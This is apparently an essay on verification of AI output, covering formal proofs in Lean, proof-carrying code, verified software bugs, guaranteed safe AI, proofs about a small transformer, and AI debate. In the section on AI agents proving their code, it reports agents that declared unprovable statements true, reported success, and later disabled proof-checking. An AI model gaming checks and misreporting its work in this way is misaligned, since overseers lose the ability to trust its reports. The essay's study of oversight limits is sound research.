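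Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability isn't part of being a proof, and that people survey an argument to find out whether it is a proof. David Hilbert's formal definition, about a century old, supports Teller because it doesn't mention a reader. It defines a proof as a sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule (Nesterov, 2026, *Can AI truly prove anything?*). Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has submitted an article that strictly followed this definition, so by Hilbert's standard the Riemann archive has a better claim to be a proof than almost anything in a journal.

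But Tymoczko could give up the word "proof" and still ask how anyone knows that the computer's part is correct. The usual answer is that long human proofs raise the same question. A reader on page 290 relies on remembering that page 10 was fine, and on other people's word for the theorems the proof cites. Tyler Burge argued in the 1990s that this reliance doesn't turn mathematics into an experimental science. Memory keeps an earlier justification available without adding to it. Someone who accepts a theorem from a colleague or a computer uses their eyes and ears to receive the message, but what they see and hear need not be their evidence that the theorem is true. However, Burge allows people to take a source at its word only when they have no particular reason to doubt it, and the false Collatz proof of July 2026 gave them such a reason.

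Mathematicians rely on each other's word. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, a history of how people have accepted proofs, notes that no referee read the whole original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors. Mathematicians announced that the proof was complete in 1983, but one case stayed open until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith settled it in a proof of more than 1,200 pages.

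Tymoczko was right, I think most people would now grant, that belief in the four-color theorem depends on facts about the world.

Belief in most large theorems also rests on empirical evidence, and the quality of that evidence matters more than its kind. The evidence for the four-color theorem improved in 2005, when Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that the small kernel of the proof assistant Coq could check in full. In *AI is turning math into a science*, Cutts (2026) updates Tymoczko's point by saying that mathematicians used to be both the telescope and the astronomer, and that AI is changing this.

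### Proof as a social process

Also in 1979, the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, which used an argument about mathematics to attack the idea that programmers should prove their software correct. As Kallel and El Louadi (2026) summarize the argument in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, a theorem becomes reliable because many people read, doubt, simplify, teach, generalize and use it over a long time. Formal verifications are long, mechanical and unreadable, so nobody puts them through this process and they never earn the same trust.

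The process has had successes. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, questions from Nick Katz, one of the referees, exposed a gap that took a year to repair. But Fukui also tells of Vladimir Voevodsky, who discovered years after publication that a key lemma in an important paper of his was wrong. The error survived because mathematicians rarely check a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail. Voevodsky spent his last years on foundations for computer-checked mathematics.

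Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a long paper claiming that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer declined to look for the mistake, because proofs of this claim almost always contain one and few number theorists would agree to search for it, and suggested formalizing the argument in Lean. Fukui did, with AI agents doing most of the typing, and the last step forced him to write down a claim that his manuscript had never proved. The reviewer's experience gave good reason to suspect a mistake, but the formal check was needed to find the gap.

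DeMillo's own comparison is less favorable to the social process than he intends. Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a post on his blog, contrasts Alpöge's proof with a 940-page one that Alessandro Masullo of Stanford wrote without AI. Brian Conrad, a number theorist there, had been reviewing Masullo's proof for months, and it still needed major revision before experts could judge whether the method works. DeMillo sees this as real review, in which reviewers question the ideas, but months of expert labor had not produced a verdict.

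### Specification, regress and utility

DeMillo and Lipton returned to the subject in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), after OpenAI released its 722 papers. They call the release industrial pollution and make three objections to computer-checked AI proofs, under the headings of specification, regress and utility.

The objection about specification is that an AI that writes its own definitions could get one wrong and flawlessly prove the wrong thing. Euler made a similar mistake with his formula for solids with flat faces, which states that the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Euler hadn't thought to exclude such solids, and mathematicians needed another hundred years to settle the definition. DeMillo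 and Lipton go further and predict that the definitions will never settle for truly interesting theorems, so formal provers will always report failure.

That prediction is wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis are both interesting, and Lean accepted proofs of both. Euler's formula is also an awkward example, because it is false without the exclusions. Human readers accepted Euler's version, but a sound kernel would have rejected every attempt to prove it.

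The milder claim, that a person must judge the definitions, holds up. Kallel and El Louadi trace the reason to the philosopher James Fetzer, writing in 1988. For a program to confirm that a formal statement matches an informal question, someone must first write the question as a second formal statement. Someone must then confirm that this second statement matches the question. However many formal versions people add, a person eventually has to judge that one of them means what they had in mind.

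Kallel and El Louadi also measured how much there is to judge in ten results that OpenAI released with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. But the statements introduced 218 definitions of their own, whereas the Riemann statement used Mathlib's. OpenAI's records listed the whole release as reviewed by an AI agent.

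One of the ten, a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, set off a public dispute. (The conjecture says that certain infinite groups are fully determined by an algebra built from each.) A critic claimed that the groups in the proof fail a condition that the conjecture requires. But Kallel and El Louadi found that condition, with its standard definition, in the formal statement. The kernel had therefore checked that the groups satisfy it, and the critic could be right only if the kernel or some underlying definition was wrong. The dispute was still going four weeks later, and some participants had settled it for themselves by asking language models who was right. The formal statement is 223 lines long, but few people know both Lean and the relevant algebra well enough to judge it.

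The regress objection is that every checker must itself be checked. DeMillo and Lipton argue that to accept an AI's Lean proof, a mathematician must trust the AI's reasoning, the translation of that reasoning into Lean, the version of Lean and the kernel. They cite a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson, who showed that a compiler (the program that turns source code into code a machine can run) can plant a back door in other programs, including new copies of itself, while its own source code shows no sign of it.

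The AI's reasoning and the translation don't belong on this list, because whether the kernel accepts a proof doesn't depend on where the proof came from. The kernel, the compiler and the hardware are on it, and nobody can check those without using something else that might be faulty. Reading has the same problem, since a mathematician who checks a proof by hand relies on eyesight, memory and training, and can test these only by using them again or by asking colleagues who have the same weaknesses. If an endless chain of possible doubts ruled out knowledge, it would also rule out the knowledge that DeMillo and Lipton want to protect.

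The practical questions are how likely each link is to fail and whether several would fail together. The Collatz affair is strong evidence for DeMillo and Lipton on this point, though they wrongly blame blind spots shared by the two kernels, which actually had different bugs. The best answer so far is a kernel with its own correctness proof, such as con-leche.

DeMillo and Lipton also warn of a "Single Point of Collapse", where one false lemma in a shared library could support many false theorems. This is true, but a formal library is unusually easy to check again, since a corrected kernel can recheck all of Mathlib in minutes. Human mathematics has also had collapses. Fukui describes the Italian school of algebraic geometry, whose celebrated results from the 1880s to the 1930s rested on unsound foundations. Oscar Zariski and André Weil had to rebuild the subject.

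The utility objection is that an unreadable proof is of little use even if it is correct. DeMillo and Lipton write that such a proof, once verified, transmits a single bit. A student can't take a technique from it and use it elsewhere. DeMillo and Lipton add that results which assume a conjecture are valid whether or not the conjecture is true, so proving it changes little.

Sometimes, though, people only need to know that a theorem is true. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime. Mathematicians could guarantee its answers only by assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge's archive also proves. The proof supplies that guarantee, and a programmer who uses the test would gain nothing more from reading it. People can also read and explain an AI's proof. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points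 in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, five mathematicians published a short version the same day, having checked it themselves. Alpöge writes in his note that he intends to understand his own proof and explain it to others.

### Authority and reliability

Others who doubt the value of unread proofs don't dispute that the theorems are true. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable, so that each person can in principle check it alone instead of taking anyone's word for it. But a patient person could in principle check a Lean proof alone too, since every step follows a fixed rule. They would spend years on it and learn very little. So on this view, the archive's real failing is that it offers no insight. That is a good reason to want another proof, but it doesn't cast doubt on the theorem.

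The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), says that he believes results verified in Lean but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic. Lean performs the skeptic's checks mechanically, but a reader who sees only its certificate hasn't had any of their own doubts answered. Friedman is right that such a reader relies on authority, but trusting Lean is more like trusting an instrument than taking an expert's word, because anyone can rerun it, feed it false proofs or compare its results with those of other kernels.

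Hales values mathematics most for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". His experience with his proof of the Kepler conjecture helps explain why. Fukui recounts that after years of work, the referees were reportedly only 99% certain of the proof and couldn't check all the computations. Hales then organized a formal proof.

This attitude fits *reliabilism*, Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that mostly yields true beliefs. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied the idea to computer simulations, which have far too many steps for a scientist to follow. Under their *computational reliabilism*, scientists may believe the results of a reliable simulation, and they can show that it is reliable without following its steps. They can test the program against known answers, check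 whether its results survive changes in the model, look at the record of similar programs and draw on expert judgment.

Reliability alone isn't enough to justify a belief. Suppose someone finds an unlabeled memory stick with a program that reads proofs and prints "valid" or "invalid". The program is a perfect copy of con-leche, but the finder doesn't know that and has never tested it. By Goldman's definition, the finder is justified in believing whatever it prints. Most people would call that belief reckless, because the finder would have believed a program that always prints "valid" just as readily. Laurence BonJour raised this objection in 1980 with the example of a reliably clairvoyant man who has no evidence of his ability.

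Durán and Formanek have a better answer than Goldman's bare definition allows, because a user can have tests and track records. But their answer makes knowledge depend largely on the user's evidence of reliability. That seems right for anyone who has to answer for a decision, since an overseer who trusts an untested detector is lucky if it works.

It is also hard to say what a process is reliable *at*. Until July 2026, Lean's official kernel had a long and good record with proofs written in good faith, but it was unreliable on proofs that exploited its handling of nested types. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between such descriptions the generality problem. A track record covers only similar cases, and someone has to decide which cases are similar. A proof that a checker is sound on every input removes the need for that decision.

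### Knowing that, knowing why and building on a result

The people in this dispute often want different things from a proof, such as knowing *that* a theorem is true or knowing *why* it is true. Mathematicians also want to use the proof's ideas to solve other problems.

So far, the Riemann proof has only let people know that the theorem is true. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Even a proof short enough to read in full can leave the reader baffled. In July 2026 the AI model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when one can reverse a transformation made of polynomials. A brief calculation confirms the counterexample, so anyone who knows the algebra can follow the whole proof. Yet *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Terence Tao thought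 the counterexample looked like a "massive miracle" and wrote an explanation of where it might have come from.

Building on a result takes more than knowing that it is true. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis credits his solution of a classical problem in his field to a definition from another of his papers, and he values the definition more. Chuma and colleagues report Tao's worry that AI results are leading to little new mathematics of this kind. The people who prompt the AI often can't answer questions or give talks about the result, and fewer seminars and collaborations follow.

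Oversight mostly requires knowing that something is true, rather than knowing why. Someone deciding whether to run an AI-written payment program needs to know that it never sends the same payment twice. They don't need to read the long proof that shows why, provided they understand what the specification counts as "the same payment" and have evidence that the checker works. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) divides the work this way, with the verifier checking the answer and the human checking the question.

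But a fact about an AI system, unlike a theorem, may stop being true. A company can retrain the model, or its users can start asking for something new, and a check's measured error rate may then no longer apply. To judge whether it does, the overseer needs some idea of why the check works, even if nobody ever understands the material the check examines. An overseer who knows only that a system failed a check can switch the system off, but they need to know why it failed before they can repair it.

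## Proofs about software and neural networks

Overseers mostly want assurances about what happens in the world, for example that a program won't leak a password or that a robot won't hit anyone. But a proof can only cover a mathematical description of the program and its surroundings, so somebody has to judge whether the description matches reality. Descriptions of ordinary software match best, because a program is already an exact text.

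### Code that arrives with a proof

The core of an operating system sometimes has to run code written by outsiders. A packet filter, for example, looks at every message arriving from the network and picks out the ones a particular application needs. It has to be fast, but a bad filter running inside the core could read or damage anything in the machine's memory. The system can run the filter through an interpreter that checks each memory access, which is slow. Or it can accept only filters signed by trusted authors, who may still make mistakes.

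Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that the author should send a proof along with the code. In 1997 Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, gave the details:

1. The user of the code publishes a safety policy. It lists the permitted operations, the conditions for each, and what must hold when the code starts and finishes.
2. A simple procedure goes through the code one instruction at a time and builds a logical formula. If an instruction reads the memory cell eight places after some address, the formula requires that the program be allowed to read that cell. If the whole formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
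3. The producer proves the formula and attaches the proof to the code.
4. The user's machine builds the formula again from the code it received and checks that the attached proof proves it. After that the code can run at full speed, as often as the user likes.

The producer does all the hard work, including finding a statement for each loop that stays true on every pass. The user doesn't have to trust the producer. If someone tampers with the code in transit, the formula changes and the old proof usually fails. If the proof still works, the altered code is also safe. In Necula's tests, packet filters of this kind ran ten times faster than interpreted ones. The basic proof checker, like Lean's kernel, is small, and Necula estimated that a naive version takes "only a couple of pages of code".

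Besides the checker, the user has to trust the policy. Necula's main example is a hand-written routine that adds up the integers in a list. Its policy requires it to read only valid memory and, if it finishes, to return an integer. A routine that ignored the list and always returned 0 would also satisfy this policy. The policy is enough if the goal is only to protect an operating system's memory, but a proof that the routine satisfies it doesn't show that the sums are right.

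### Repairing a specification

To prove that a program does its job, someone first has to write down the job. For sorting, the earlier row of zeros showed that it isn't enough to require the output to be in order, and even an empty list would pass. Suppose the input is (3, 1, 3) and someone keeps adding requirements until only the right answer passes:

| Requirements so far | A list that passes |
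|---|---|
| The output is in order | |
| It also has as many entries as the input | (0, 0, 0) |
| Every value in the input also appears in the output, and vice versa | (1, 1, 3) |
| Each value appears equally often in both | (1, 3, 3), the correct answer |

The last requirement makes the two before it unnecessary, because only a rearrangement of the input can meet it. Even the full specification may leave out something the user wants. If a program sorts a list of customers by surname, the specification allows it to put the Smiths in any order, but the user may have wanted them to stay in order of age.

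Experts make the same mistake. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that the language model GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element in the result to appear in both lists and ruled out repeated elements. Expert reviewers had labeled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The fix was to replace "if" with "if and only if", so that an element is in the result exactly when it is in both lists.

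An automated test found this error. The test takes correct pairs of inputs and outputs, changes the outputs, and counts how many of the wrong outputs the specification rejects. For the lists (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4), the correct result is (2, 3). The faulty specification would also have accepted (2), (3) or an empty list.

The test depends on someone knowing the correct outputs, and sometimes only the user does. If a user asks a program to remove duplicates from (1, 2, 3, 2, 4), they may want (1, 2, 3, 4) or (1, 3, 4). Programmers could write an exact specification for either version and prove that a program meets it. Lahiri concludes that only the user can settle whether a specification is right.

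### Where the bugs in verified software are

Software that comes with a proof can still have bugs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found 16 bugs in three verified programs that keep shared data consistent across several computers. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications. The researchers searched the proved protocols for more than eight months and found no errors, although such protocols are notoriously hard to get right.

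One of the programs, Chapar, relied on an algorithm that assumes a reliable network, but its developers had connected it to the network through UDP, a protocol that can lose messages or deliver them twice. Fonseca and colleagues constructed a case in which an old update arrived a second time and overwrote a newer one, so a user could see the reply to a request but not the request itself. The proof was valid, but only for a reliable network. Two of the bugs in the tools were worse, because they could lead the verifier to approve incorrect programs.

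A test from April 2026 had a similar result with code written by AI. Ten AI agents had built lean-zip, a file compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that left the data unchanged at both steps would also satisfy this theorem, so it can't be the whole specification. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger at kirancodes.me describes removing the proofs and having a Claude agent test the code with fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of strange inputs. After 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code.

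It did find two bugs elsewhere. Nobody had proved anything about the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, and it crashed on a 156-byte file labeled as containing several exabytes of data. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses when it runs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is close to the largest number the machine can hold, the sum wraps around to a small number. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes and tries to read far more data into them. Even con-leche, the proof checker with its own correctness proof, depends on this runtime, which that proof doesn't cover.

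Bugs can also be inside the proved parts, which held up in the examples so far. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused real decryption failures in a protocol of the messaging app Signal. The other four were inside the verified specifications and proofs. They included a wrong constant and a wrong definition of multiplication, which undermined other proofs that assumed it. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines hax, a tool that translates Rust programs into a language for proofs. If the translation changes what a program does, the proof is about a different program from the one people run.

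Cryspen, the company that develops libcrux, describes what such proofs cover in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. It reports that HACL*, an older library with about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources, had several bugs in nine years of use. That is few for a library of this size, and I doubt ordinary testing would have done as well, but "verified" didn't mean free of bugs.

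### AI agents that have to prove their code

Proof-carrying code never became the normal way to distribute software, and one obvious reason is that proofs took so much work to write. AI has made them much easier to produce. SoTA Letters' *Proofs, Not Prayers* describes a plan that Max von Hippel, the co-founder of a company that works on formal specifications, calls scalable formal oversight. An AI system asked to build an app would also have to submit a machine-checked proof that the app is free of vulnerabilities and unintended behavior, which puts the AI in the role of the untrusted producer in Necula's arrangement. The same research program includes monitors that enforce exact rules about what an AI system may do while it is running.

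In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic write security software, including encryption routines and programs for secure connections, in a language called SPARK. A tool turned the code and its specifications into small statements to prove, and proved 49,280 of them. Philipp gave the agents general directions and reviewed their work, but wrote none of the code or proofs. One encryption component took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed six weeks for a comparable one. From this single comparison, and allowing for review and preparation, Philipp estimates that using the agents reduced human effort by a factor of 20 to 40.

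Some of the 49,280 proofs showed that components such as the standard hash functions compute the right result. The proofs for the connection programs and the newer encryption schemes showed only that the code never crashes in certain ways, for instance by reading outside its allotted memory.

The difference mattered in SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers. Both sides compute an encryption key by scrambling together four pieces of data in a fixed order. The agent swapped the second and third. Every proof still succeeded, because no specification covered the order. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, the standard program for this job, also succeeded, but OpenSSH couldn't decrypt the first encrypted message. Testing two copies of the agent's program against each other would have missed the error, because both would have computed the same wrong key.

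In another component, an encoding routine always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest of several security settings. The routine passed all its proofs and the official tests for that setting, but failed the tests for the larger settings.

The agents also did things that look a lot like cheating. SPARK lets a programmer declare a fact to be true without proving it. When an agent couldn't prove some of the required statements, it declared them true and reported success. Philipp noticed and forbade this, but later an agent switched off proof-checking for many sections of the code instead. An automatic ban on this would not have worked, because some sections, such as those that communicate with the network, legitimately need checking switched off, so a person has to review where it is off. The prover never accepted a false proof, but an agent trying to pass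 can change what the prover has to prove.

People therefore still have to write or at least judge the specifications, and this has become the slow part. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) and *AuXSpec* (2026) treat specification as the main obstacle to producing verified code in bulk. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) points out that a theorem prover can check code conclusively once the specification captures what the user wants, but that existing ways of evaluating specifications are limited.

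*Verus-SpecGym* tests whether AI can do this job with 581 tasks based on programming-contest problems. It checks the results against inputs that contestants devised to break each other's programs, which catch subtle errors that automatically generated tests tend to miss. This is sensible, but contest problems come with complete descriptions of what the program should do, which most people who want software have never written.

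TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, asks the user for the missing information. It generates several candidate programs, finds an input for which their outputs differ, and shows the user that input with one of the outputs. A user who wants the shared elements of two lists might see the lists (1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 3) with the result (2, 2). If they reject it, the system learns that they don't want repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgments about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but the method relies on something people can do, which is recognize a wrong answer when they see one.

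Verifiers also have a limit that better AI will not remove. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider a verifier that is never wrong about whether a program eventually stops, though it may return "don't know". Suppose a program runs this verifier on its own code, then runs forever if the verifier returns "it stops" and stops at once otherwise. The verifier can't return "it stops", because that would make the answer false. So the program does stop, and anyone who trusts the verifier can work this out, although the verifier can never report it. This limit matters little in practice, because although a sound verifier has to reject some good programs, programmers can write them differently.

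### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan is to extend this method from programs to everything an AI system does. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that a safety-critical AI system should come with three things:

- a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which states what effects are acceptable;
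- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the road, the weather and the behavior of other drivers. The specification would be a set of rules about collisions and traffic law. The car's neural networks could remain as unreadable as they are now. The proof could be unreadable too, because Dalrymple and colleagues argue that people need to understand only the program that checks it, which may be a few hundred lines long.

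A proof can only connect the three parts. Nobody can prove that the world model matches the world, or that the specification covers everything people would regard as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers, who may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. A proof based on how people drove before would still be valid, but it would no longer apply to actual traffic.

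One of their three replies is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then a system proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but the model has to be very accurate for the guarantee to be useful. Over a thousand steps, the guarantee is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but 37% if ε is one in a thousand. And ε would normally have to come from observation, so the final figure is no more certain than a measured error rate. For human behavior, which is especially hard to predict, they suggest listing everything people might do and proving safety for all of it. That avoids the guesswork, but a car that must be provably safe even if any pedestrian may jump in front of it at any moment would have to drive slowly.

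Another reply is that accurate world models must be possible, because the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans reliably. I don't find this convincing, because a safety proof requires a model that is right about every path the system might take, while an attacker only needs to predict the world well along one path that works.

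The last reply is the best. Every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and people who build a world model at least write them down where others can examine them. If nobody can model the world well enough to show that a system is safe, other methods presumably can't show it either. This seems right to me as a comparison with ordinary testing. It is a good argument for writing world models, but it gives no reason to think the resulting guarantees will be strong.

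The safety specification may be even harder than the world model. Suppose people want a chatbot never to give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A developer might instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then the verifier needs a way to find out what a neural network believes. Or the developer might forbid something measurable that usually accompanies harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a stand-in may fail just when a capable system optimizes against it, as test scores stop measuring learning when schools teach to the test.

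Physical harm is easier to specify, as long as the rule is narrow. They suggest DNA-making machines that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. Such a machine would be valuable, but the guarantee covers only the pathogens on the list, so the machine could still make a dangerous sequence that nobody had thought to include. Nobody can complete the list from physics alone, because whether a new molecule is toxic depends on details of human cells that scientists have to discover by experiment.

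Social harms are the hardest case. Von Hippel admits that formal oversight won't stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon. Nor will it help when companies use AI for profitable activities that harm society, such as gambling on house prices or military operations. Each bet might satisfy any specification a programmer could write for it, and the damage would come from all the bets together. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, adds that a world model can predict what might happen but can't determine what a system should do when people's goals or values conflict. A specification has to settle such conflicts in advance, and a prover can't help with that.

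Most of what people have built since 2024 is limited to rules about software. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) describes a program that decides which actions an AI system may carry out. Machine-checked proofs cover the program's specification but not the running program, which the developers instead compared with the specification on more than 70,000 random inputs. The first comparison exposed a bug within 188 inputs, and later ones found no disagreement.

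This result is useful, but it replaces a worst-case guarantee with a statistical one. The 70,000 inputs covered seven properties, with about 10,000 for each. If the program broke one of these properties on 3 inputs in 10,000, then 10,000 random tests would still find no violation about 5% of the time. An AI system trying to get around the rules also wouldn't choose its inputs at random.

### Proofs about a network's own behavior

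All these methods check a neural network's code or its actions without looking inside the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved something about a network itself, though a very small one. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, but with a single layer. It receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to name the largest. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and the copies gave the right answer 99.92% of the time on average.

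The specification here is completely clear. The claim to prove is that a network's accuracy, averaged over all possible inputs, is at least some figure. Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument, which people can read, that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network with this design. The second is the calculation itself, which a computer does on the weights of one particular network. The length of the proof is essentially the number of arithmetic operations in that calculation.

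The most direct proof tries every input, which gives the exact accuracy. There are 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million, and checking them takes about 140 trillion operations. Adding a fifth number to the input would multiply the number of cases by 64. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 text fragments has more than 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 fragments, so no computer will ever try them all.

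To find shorter proofs, the researchers had to work out how the network does its job. The network gives each number a weight, called attention, and mostly copies the number with the most attention. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4. If the input is 50, 49, 49 and 49, the 50 gets 3.4 times the attention of each 49, or a little over half the total. If the other three numbers are 47, the 50 gets about 40 times the attention of each, or nearly all of the total.

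One shorter proof uses the fact that the attention part of the network produces a weighted average. If the network is right on certain simpler inputs, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it must also be right on inputs that mix them. The proof therefore has to go through combinations of three numbers instead of four, and it can reuse much of the arithmetic. Still shorter proofs look at only two numbers at a time and assume the worst about the rest. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies in all, with results like these:

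| Proof | Average accuracy guaranteed | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Combinations of three numbers | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Two numbers at a time | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Two at a time, without one of the tricks described below | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Two at a time, with part of the network simplified and a crude limit on the error | 0.0003% | 2 million |

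The networks are the same in every row and are nearly always right. Only the part of their accuracy that can be proved shrinks. The second proof takes four million times less work than the first and lowers the provable accuracy by less than five percentage points. Further reductions in work lower it much more steeply, and the last proof guarantees practically nothing.

Assuming the worst weakens the guarantee so much because the worst cases often can't happen together. Suppose the network's margin in favor of the right answer is the sum of two parts that depend on the same input number. For one value of that number the parts are 5 and −4, and for another they are −4 and 5. The margin is 1 either way, so the network is right both times. But a proof that saves time by finding the minimum of each part separately gets −4 and −4. It can only show that the margin is at least −8, so it counts the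 case as a failure. One of the researchers' tricks reduces this loss by moving whatever the two parts share into one of them before taking the minimums. It raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

Tricks like that work only when someone has found a pattern to exploit. Much of what remains in a trained network looks like noise, small numbers with no apparent purpose. If 10,000 such numbers, each of size 1, have random signs, the size of their sum is typically around 100. But someone writing a proof can't assume that the signs are random. Unless they calculate the sum or establish some pattern, they have to allow for all the numbers having the same sign, which gives 10,000. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified several tables of weights before multiplying them together. The actual error in the product was small, but the limit they could prove was orders of magnitude larger,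 which made the resulting guarantee useless. In a network with many layers, the limit would become more inflated with each layer.

AI systems have become much better at finding proofs since 2024, and they might discover patterns that the researchers missed, but they can't find a short proof where none exists. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why a network's errors don't build up, or at least none that a person could understand. Similarly, about a tenth of the digits of π seem to be zeros, as one would expect if the digits had no pattern, but nobody knows how to prove it.

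The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the experiment, concluded from it that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must allow for every way in which the parts of a network could interact, including ways that make no difference in practice. ARC has turned to explanations that replace proofs with best guesses. For the small network, one such guess came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did, but unlike them, it could be too high.

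## Debates too long for the judge to read

A proof needs an exact statement to prove, and nobody can state exactly what it means for a legal contract to protect a client or for research to be sound. The standard in such cases is what careful people would conclude after reading everything, but AI systems produce more than people can read. Debate is a proposed way to reach the same conclusion with very little human reading.

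*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue with each other in front of a human judge. Both systems see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, and training rewards the winner.

Suppose two systems, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Neither lists all the advantages of each place. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was already a good enough objection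 to Alaska.

### One path out of a million

A question with an exact answer shows how much reading this can save. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. There are 82,025 primes up to 1,048,576, which is 2²⁰. Suppose the judge can test whether a single number is prime but has no time to test a million of them. The debate then goes like this:

1. Alice states the total, and also how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. The two figures must add up to her total.
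2. Bob picks the half whose figure he says is wrong.
3. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob picks again, and so on.
4. After 20 splits only one number is left, and Alice has committed herself to whether it is prime. The judge tests it.

If Alice claims 82,026 primes, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, because two true counts can't add up to a false total. The true counts are 43,390 and 38,635, so she might say 43,390 and 38,636. Bob knows the second is false and picks it. He can pick a false count in the same way at every stage, until Alice is left with a false claim about a single number. If she had given the right total and the right counts all the way down, Bob would have had nothing false to pick and would have lost. So if both sides play as well as possible, the honest one wins.

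The judge checks 20 additions and one of 1,048,576 possible final claims. Doubling the range would add only one step. Similarly, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that if a debate can decide a problem at all, it can do so in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

However, the judge hasn't read the argument, and the 20 steps prove very little by themselves. Suppose Alice lies and Bob can't count primes, so he tosses a coin to pick each half. If she puts her error in only one half each time, he reaches a false claim about a single number with probability 1 in 1,048,576. Otherwise the judge sees 20 correct additions and a true claim about one number, just as if Alice had been honest. The transcript is evidence for her total only if Bob could find a false half and was trying to. Freivalds' test doesn't have this weakness, because its coin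 tosses expose a wrong product without help from anyone who knows the right one.

Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player. That inference assumes that both players are good and want to win.

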